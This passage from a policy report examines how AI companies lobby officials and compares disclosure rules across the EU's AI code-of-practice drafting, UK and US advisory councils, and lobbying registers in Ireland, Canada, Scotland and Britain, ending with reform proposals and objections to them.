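The other participants had much less opportunity to speak. They attended working group meetings and crowded plenaries, for which they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting, and could respond to a speaker only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were possible.

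Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Those stakeholders did outnumber the developers, but a company that can question a chair directly has less need to win votes in an online poll.

There is a fair case for separate workshops with the providers, because they would have to carry out the code and knew how their models worked, and a voluntary code would achieve little if none of them signed it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. These reasons did not require the workshops to go unrecorded, however. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

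The Commission's rules on expert groups would have required minutes and a public list of members, but they appear not to have applied because the Commission ran the drafting as a consultation. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, who was looking for allies, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked the people up afterwards. An outsider would have found it even harder to learn which AI companies had attended.

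Because the drafts were public, some of the lobbying could be traced. Microsoft and Google had both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The second draft listed it among the systemic risks that companies must assess, and the third moved it to the optional list. The companies' papers don't prove that they caused the change, because the chairs had also heard from governments and hundreds of other organisations. Minutes of the workshops could have shown whether the companies made the same request there and how the chairs responded.

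Most of the people quoted in the interviews came from organisations outside the workshops, so they could describe their own exclusion much better than what happened inside. The Commission might have corrected or confirmed their account, but it had not replied to the investigators by the time they published.

The investigation also raised a question about the consultants who helped to run the process. The AI Office had hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to insiders, their work included summarising the written comments that went into the drafting. All three had links to companies that the code would cover:

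- Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant.
- Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
- Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, which charges members €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied EU conflict-of-interest policy, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. He wanted to know whether the three had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked. The Commission had asked bidders about conflicts of interest, so it presumably had their answers. Wavestone would not say what it had done for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy. The other two did not respond.

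In June 2025, the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman about the alleged conflicts of interest, saying the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). It is unclear how the complaint ended. The Ombudsman can't bind the Commission but, unlike a campaign group, can inspect its files.

The chairs delivered the final code in July 2025, two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta refused, so privileged access to the drafting evidently did not produce a text that every company liked.

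### The UK's AI Energy Council

The UK has no general law on advisory committees, so departments decide how open each council is. The AI Energy Council first met in April 2025 to advise on supplying data centres with electricity. Peter Kyle and Ed Miliband, then the technology and energy secretaries, co-chaired it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have seats, alongside energy companies, the energy regulator and the operator of the electricity system.

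Ministers chose these organisations and named them publicly. The members speak for their companies, so their main interest is obvious. Nobody has to publish the members' personal shareholdings. The public can't attend meetings. The government has published accounts of meetings, but no general rule sets out what they must contain or how soon they must appear.

Ministers' transparency returns may not cover the council's meetings either, because they leave out meetings with government advisory groups. If the department treats the council as an advisory group, a Google executive could ask the energy secretary for faster grid connections at a council meeting, and the returns would not show it. Moving a conversation from a private office to a formal council can therefore reduce what a British department has to disclose, whereas in the US it should increase disclosure.

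### Exemptions, subgroups and side meetings

| | Science council | Homeland Security board | EU code of practice | UK AI Energy Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | President | Homeland security secretary | AI Office | Ministers |
| Interests | Employers public; any financial reports confidential | Employers public | Chairs' biographies public; no full list of participants | Companies public |
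| Meetings | Open by law, with exceptions; none held by 6 November 2026 | Closed | Plenaries for participants; workshops for providers | Closed |
| Papers | Minutes required after a meeting | Framework published; no duty to release minutes | Drafts and code published; provider workshop minutes not shared, according to insiders | Government accounts of meetings |

Formal councils have the most developed disclosure rules of any informal channel. All four bodies named at least some of the people involved, while most private dinners have no public guest list. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opened its meetings only after a lawsuit. The gaps in disclosure are mostly in the exemptions and in work done outside the formal meetings.

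The science council's order allows it to create standing subcommittees and "ad hoc groups, including technical advisory groups", which give preliminary information to the council. Because these groups would report only to the council, FACA's rules on notice and open meetings probably wouldn't apply to them. The order doesn't limit the groups to council members. OpenAI has no seat on the council, but its engineers could join a technical group on AI and help write a paper in private. The full council would then have to deliberate on the paper in public before adopting it.

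The council was also supposed to advise a body that is harder to observe, the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force". It consists of cabinet officials, Trump appointees and White House staff, and it adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If all its members are full-time officials, the 2005 Cheney ruling would let the task force invite Huang or Zuckerberg as guests without a vote or veto and still stay outside FACA.

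Council members can also reach the president outside the council. Huang and Zuckerberg were both invited to the White House lunch on 29 September 2026, more than five weeks before the council's first scheduled meeting. FACA does not cover a member's separate conversations with the president, even about a subject on the council's agenda.

The Commission's rules require published minutes of meetings with senior officials, so a side meeting with one in Brussels could be better documented than the drafting process. If Google had taken its January 2025 complaint to one of the 13 drafting chairs instead, those rules would not have applied, because the chairs were outside experts, not Commission staff.

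## What stricter registers show, and proposals to extend the rules

Irish law makes AI companies report their own contacts with officials. Under the Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015, an employer with more than ten staff must file a return three times a year if its people have lobbied. The return lists the officials lobbied, the subject and the result the company wanted. Ministers, their special advisers, members of parliament and the most senior civil servants count as officials.

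### OpenAI's returns in Ireland

The Lobbying.ie return on deputy prime minister Simon Harris's visit to OpenAI's headquarters also records that Niamh Smyth, a junior minister, attended the company's event for small businesses at Dogpatch Labs, a start-up centre in Dublin. Another return lists two virtual meetings, on 13 January and 18 March.

British logs often leave out contacts like the first two. The Cabinet Office kept Keir Starmer's tour of Palantir's office out of his return by classing it as a visit, and a minister's appearance at a company event doesn't automatically count as a meeting. In Ireland OpenAI reported the contacts itself, so disclosure didn't depend on how the ministers' departments classed them.

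OpenAI discloses much less about its meetings elsewhere. Its lobbying reports in Washington don't name the officials it met. In London it has no duty to file anything about its own staff's lobbying, and the public knows of Sam Altman's dinners with Peter Kyle only from the government's side. If a senior minister or official from each place visited its headquarters, the company's own filings would show the following:

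| | Official's name | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Yes | Within four months, or exact if the company adds it | Yes, with the result it wanted |
| US | No, only the department, if a registered lobbyist took part | Within three months | Issues for the quarter |
| EU | No | No | Laws and policies it follows, updated yearly |
| UK | No filing | No filing | No filing |

The Irish form still doesn't show which officials attended which meetings. It lists the two separately, with a note that each official took part in at least one of the activities but not necessarily all. OpenAI gave the number of meetings as "2-5", a range on the form. A meeting that covered several subjects can also appear in several returns, so adding up a company's returns may count it more than once.

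### Canada's eight-hour threshold

Canada requires companies that meet its registration threshold to file a separate report for each conversation with a senior official, by the 15th of the following month. The Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) explains that on 19 January 2026 the threshold fell from 32 hours of lobbying in four weeks to eight. Far more companies now meet it.

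Canada's old threshold of 32 hours, dating from 2009, came from American law. It is 20% of four 40-hour weeks, the same share as in the US Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). The new threshold of eight hours is 5%, and Canada adds together the hours of everyone at the company.

The hypothetical chief executive who spends 26 hours a quarter on lobbying averages eight hours every four weeks. If preparation time counts in Canada too, her hours alone could put her company over the threshold, and the company would have to name her because it must list all senior officers who lobby. The six executives who each spend 15% of their time on lobbying would together reach 144 hours in four weeks, 18 times the Canadian threshold, yet their company has no lobbyist to report under the LDA.

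The commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, made this change without new legislation, because the Canadian statute refers only to "a significant part of the duties" and leaves her to interpret that phrase. The American 20% threshold is in the statute, so Congress would have to amend the law to change it.

Lobbyists reported 39,879 conversations in the year to March 2026, a record. The new threshold probably explains some of the increase, but it is hard to say how much. Compared with the same months two years earlier, the total was about 12% higher in April to December 2025 and 27% higher in January to March 2026. An election in April 2025 held down the first figure, which makes the two periods harder to compare. The 211 new companies and organisations that joined the register between 19 January and 5 May are more direct evidence of the threshold's effect.

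Chiefs of staff appeared in 3,609 of the reports and ministers in 2,843. Chiefs of staff are political aides, and their British equivalents, special advisers, currently have to declare only their meetings with media executives. If British lobbyists behave like Canadian ones, a log that covers only ministers omits a large share of lobbyists' contact with ministers' offices.

Canada also checks its reports against officials' recollections. Every month the commissioner's office sends 5% of new reports to the officials named in them, who must say whether the details are right. In 2025–26 officials confirmed 1,545 reports and found mistakes in 191. Some reports left out an official who was there, and more listed one who wasn't. Like the American audits, the check can't find meetings that nobody reported.

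Lobbyists must report only spoken conversations arranged in advance. They must therefore report a dinner held by invitation, but not a text message or a chance talk at a reception. Enforcement is weak too. Lobbyists filed 2,037 reports late, and the police returned three cases to the commissioner without laying charges. *Modernizing the Lobbying Act* (2026), Bélanger's submission to a parliamentary committee reviewing the law, proposes administrative fines and temporary bans on lobbying, among other reforms.

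Democracy Watch's *Stop Secret, Unethical Lobbying Campaign* argues that Canada's lobbying laws are weaker than those of a dozen other countries, including the US. That may be true of some loopholes, but it is hard to accept for meetings, because an American company's quarterly report doesn't name the officials it met.

### Scotland's longer entries

Scotland's register covers in-house lobbyists as well as consultants. Both groups report face-to-face conversations, including video calls, with ministers, members of the Scottish Parliament, special advisers and the country's top civil servant. Transparency International UK says the entries, which average 118 words compared with 11 in British ministers' returns, give the public a much better idea of why a meeting took place, what people discussed and what they agreed.

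Longer entries are not necessarily franker, because lobbyists write them and might describe a request for cheaper electricity as a discussion of "sustainable growth". Still, the Scottish entries were detailed enough for Transparency International UK to sort AI meetings by what the lobbyists wanted, which would be nearly impossible from 11-word entries.

The Scottish register leaves out emails and ordinary phone calls. But a witness told the House of Commons of Canada (2026) that lobbyists in British Columbia must file monthly reports of any communication aimed at a senior official, including letters and calls.

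### Advisers, fellows and councils under these registers

All these registers record lobbying from outside government, so they cover a company's dinners with officials better than advice from people who already work in government. Suppose an Irish minister took on a technology investor as a part-time special adviser. If OpenAI lobbied the adviser, it would have to report that. The adviser could then recommend the same policy to the minister, and nobody would have to report that conversation because it was internal.

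A fellow in a legislator's office is usually too junior to count as a senior official, and a fellow's advice to the legislator isn't lobbying. None of the registers would show who paid the fellow unless the payer also lobbied, and even then the payment might not appear.

Ireland has a better rule for advisory councils. It exempts what members say on a government working group from the lobbying register only if the group publishes its membership, terms of reference, agendas and minutes. The British exclusion for advisory groups has no such condition. If the UK adopted the Irish rule, either the AI Energy Council would have to publish proper minutes or its company members would have to report what they told ministers.

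### The Ethics and Integrity Commission's plan

The UK Ethics and Integrity Commission published the most ambitious current proposal on 9 July 2026. Keir Starmer had asked it in March to review lobbying, after allegations about Peter Mandelson's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

Its main recommendation is a register of everyone who lobbies the government, linked to departments' own meeting records on one digital platform. According to Spotlight on Corruption, lobbyists would enter their clients, meetings and other communications, what they were lobbying on and how their organisation is funded. Departments would enter the date, purpose and attendees of each meeting. In-house lobbyists would have to register, as would firms that are too small to need VAT registration or whose lobbying is incidental to other work.

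Allott (2026), in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, quotes a list that covers a much wider range of officials than the Lobbying Act, from ministers to directors, special advisers, non-executive directors and other senior government advisers "(paid or unpaid)". Officials should also refuse lobbying meetings with organisations that haven't registered, as Commissioners already do in Brussels.

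Departments would submit records of their meetings every month, and the government would publish them within two months. The releases would cover all special advisers' meetings with outside organisations, informal meetings such as those at party conferences, and lobbying through WhatsApp and other private channels.

Under these rules, the public would have learned of Varun Chandra's 16 meetings with American technology companies within a few months, without four FOI requests. Two records of each meeting would also make deletions easier to spot. If a department removed an entry because it now considered the meeting party-political, the company's entry would remain, provided the company had treated the conversation as lobbying.

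Researchers could also compare the two lists to roughly estimate how many meetings are missing from both. Transparency International UK wants each organisation to have a unique identity in the data, which would remove much of the work of matching names.

The plan does less for the channels inside government:

| | Ethics and Integrity Commission's plan | What could still go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
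| Private gatherings | Company and department both report lobbying | Conversations that both sides consider social |
| Unpaid or part-time advisers | Companies report lobbying of senior advisers | The adviser's own advice to the minister |
| Fellowship placements | Companies report lobbying only if the fellow is senior enough | Who pays the fellow, and the fellow's advice |
| Advisory councils | Companies probably report what they tell ministers | Discussion among members, if no senior official is present |

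Much depends on which exemptions Parliament writes into the law. It might well exempt answers to officials' questions or contributions to advisory councils, as Congress did in the LDA. If it exempted both, an AI company could give a great deal of policy advice without reporting it.

The maximum fine would rise from £7,500 to perhaps £75,000, closer to the $200,000 maximum in Canada and the US. But the authorities there rarely bring cases, so raising the fine probably matters less than checking for missing entries.

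### What campaigners would add

Unlock Democracy, Spotlight on Corruption and Transparency International UK welcomed the plan but think it leaves too much out. In a joint statement, *Government should seize chance to close lobbying loopholes and deliver full transparency* (Unlock Democracy, 2026), they ask for a compulsory code of conduct for lobbyists and more openness about the lobbying of parliamentarians. The commission hasn't ruled out a code but wants to see how the new system works first.

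Spotlight on Corruption also wants departments to publish details of secondments to and from their staff, the only one of these proposals aimed directly at placements. The public would then know when a technology company had lent someone to a department. Fellows paid by a foundation might not count as secondees, so the rule would have to mention them too.

It also demands that meetings with party donors be on the record whenever they touch on policy. This would help close the gap created by the party-political label, which currently lets a minister discuss government business with a donor and leave the discussion out of the log.

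Spotlight on Corruption adds that transparency wouldn't make access fair. It found that 92% of the business department's meetings under the previous government were with corporations and 2% were with civil society. Those figures came from published records, so disclosure had made the imbalance visible but had not corrected it.

### The bill on in-house lobbyists

Baroness Hayter, a Labour peer, introduced a much smaller reform in the House of Lords on 1 June 2026. Her bill would extend the existing register to in-house lobbyists. Hansard's *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill [HL]* (2026) records her telling peers that a small pressure group that hires help to see a minister ends up on the register, while a big technology company that sends its own chief executive does not.

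The bill would add OpenAI's name to the British register, but little information about its lobbying. Unlock Democracy's *Transparency campaigners welcome new lobbying Bill* points out that the public would still get only a quarterly list of who had lobbied, not whom they met or what they discussed. The exceptions for VAT and incidental lobbying would also remain. A large AI company could claim the incidental lobbying exception by saying that its main business is selling software.

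The Conservative opposition did not support the bill in its current form. Its spokesperson pointed out that a consultancy had emailed peers on behalf of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, a professional body, asking them to speak for it. That email shows another limit of the bill, since lobbying a peer who isn't a minister would still not be registrable.

The bill had its second reading on 3 July, and a list of amendments followed a week later. As of late November, UK Parliament's *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill [HL]* (2026) listed no later papers. Bills of this kind are "extremely unlikely to become law", according to Parallel Parliament's *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill [HL] 2026-27* (2026), because a single objecting MP can usually stop them.

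### The British government's position

Starmer's government had only 11 days to respond to the Ethics and Integrity Commission's report. Andy Burnham replaced him on 20 July, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook July 2026* (2026) notes.

The commission has since pressed Burnham three times in public. On 12 October its chief executive, Stu Sterling, wrote in *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On* that the government needed to improve its own data now and start work on legislation. The next day, the commission's *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards* called for faster reform. On 22 October the commission's chair, Doug Chalmers, warned that "momentum has slowed" and that the government could miss its chance to make major improvements.

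Chalmers described the plan as a blueprint on the prime minister's desk, which suggests that Burnham had not yet committed to it. The previous government had made a related promise to build a central database of ministers' meetings, but by April 2026 its Labour successor had not allocated any money for one, according to Transparency International UK.

Several of the recommendations don't need a new law. Burnham could order monthly releases and the publication of special advisers' meetings by changing the government's own guidance. That would be a fairly easy way to show that he accepts the plan, and companies would have nothing new to file.

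### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

In 2017, Democrats in Congress introduced the MAR-A-LAGO Act, which would have required the government to publish the names of visitors to the White House and to other places where the president regularly does business. Congress did not pass it. Such a law might have required the government to disclose Jensen Huang's arrival at the Florida dinner in April 2025, but not what he said to the president.

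It would also have left the 20% test unchanged and kept most SGEs' financial reports confidential. Publishing waivers and days worked would have answered many of the questions about David Sacks. Disclosing his conversations with chip makers would require a separate rule, such as one requiring officials to publish their diaries or companies to file reports like Canada's.

In December 2023, the European Commission proposed a directive on lobbying on behalf of governments outside the EU. It would not cover an American AI company that lobbies for itself. Daniel Freund's proposal would do more, because it would widen the Commission's ban on meeting unregistered lobbyists to include the AI Office's desk officers. A rule requiring those officers to publish their meetings would still be needed.

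### Objections to wider disclosure

Small organisations would bear a larger burden relative to their size. The Conservative spokesperson warned that Hayter's bill would apply the register's £1,000 annual fee to in-house lobbyists, so a small business with two of them would pay £2,000 out of a typical profit of £70,000. That calculation seems to assume that each employee registers separately. But even a single £1,000 fee is a lot for a charity that wants one meeting, and the charity would also have to spend time on the forms.

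The Ethics and Integrity Commission proposes lower fees for smaller organisations, and Ireland and Scotland exempt many employers with few staff. Neither approach is a reason to exempt OpenAI or Google. A small organisation, such as a three-person institute funded by AI investors, can also represent very rich people. British Columbia deals with this by denying its small-organisation exemption to bodies that mainly represent members' interests or campaign on issues.

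A second worry is that registration could discourage people from exercising their right to petition the government. American courts have accepted disclosure requirements for paid lobbyists, and none of these proposals would require a citizen who writes to a minister about a data centre to register. The British plan to refuse meetings with unregistered organisations is more open to this objection, because it makes registration a condition of being heard. The plan would be hard to defend if registration were slow or expensive.

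Officials might also lose candid advice. The Conservatives fear that businesses and charities would engage less freely with ministers, and a company might well hesitate to describe a flaw in its model if a 118-word account had to follow. An exemption for security matters or a delay in publication could protect such conversations. Canada's record number of reports suggests that companies keep talking to officials when they have to report it, but doesn't show whether they still speak as frankly.

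The hardest problem is displacement, where lobbying moves to channels the law doesn't cover. If a law covers only arranged meetings, a lobbyist can send a message instead. If it also covers messages, the lobbyist can ask a friend of the minister to pass one on. Companies could also put more money into fellowships and think tanks, which lobbying registers barely cover. The usual proposal is to cover every form of communication, as British Columbia does and the Ethics and Integrity Commission recommends. That works only if officials hand over what is on their phones. When the government asked Mandelson for the information on his personal phone, he declined.
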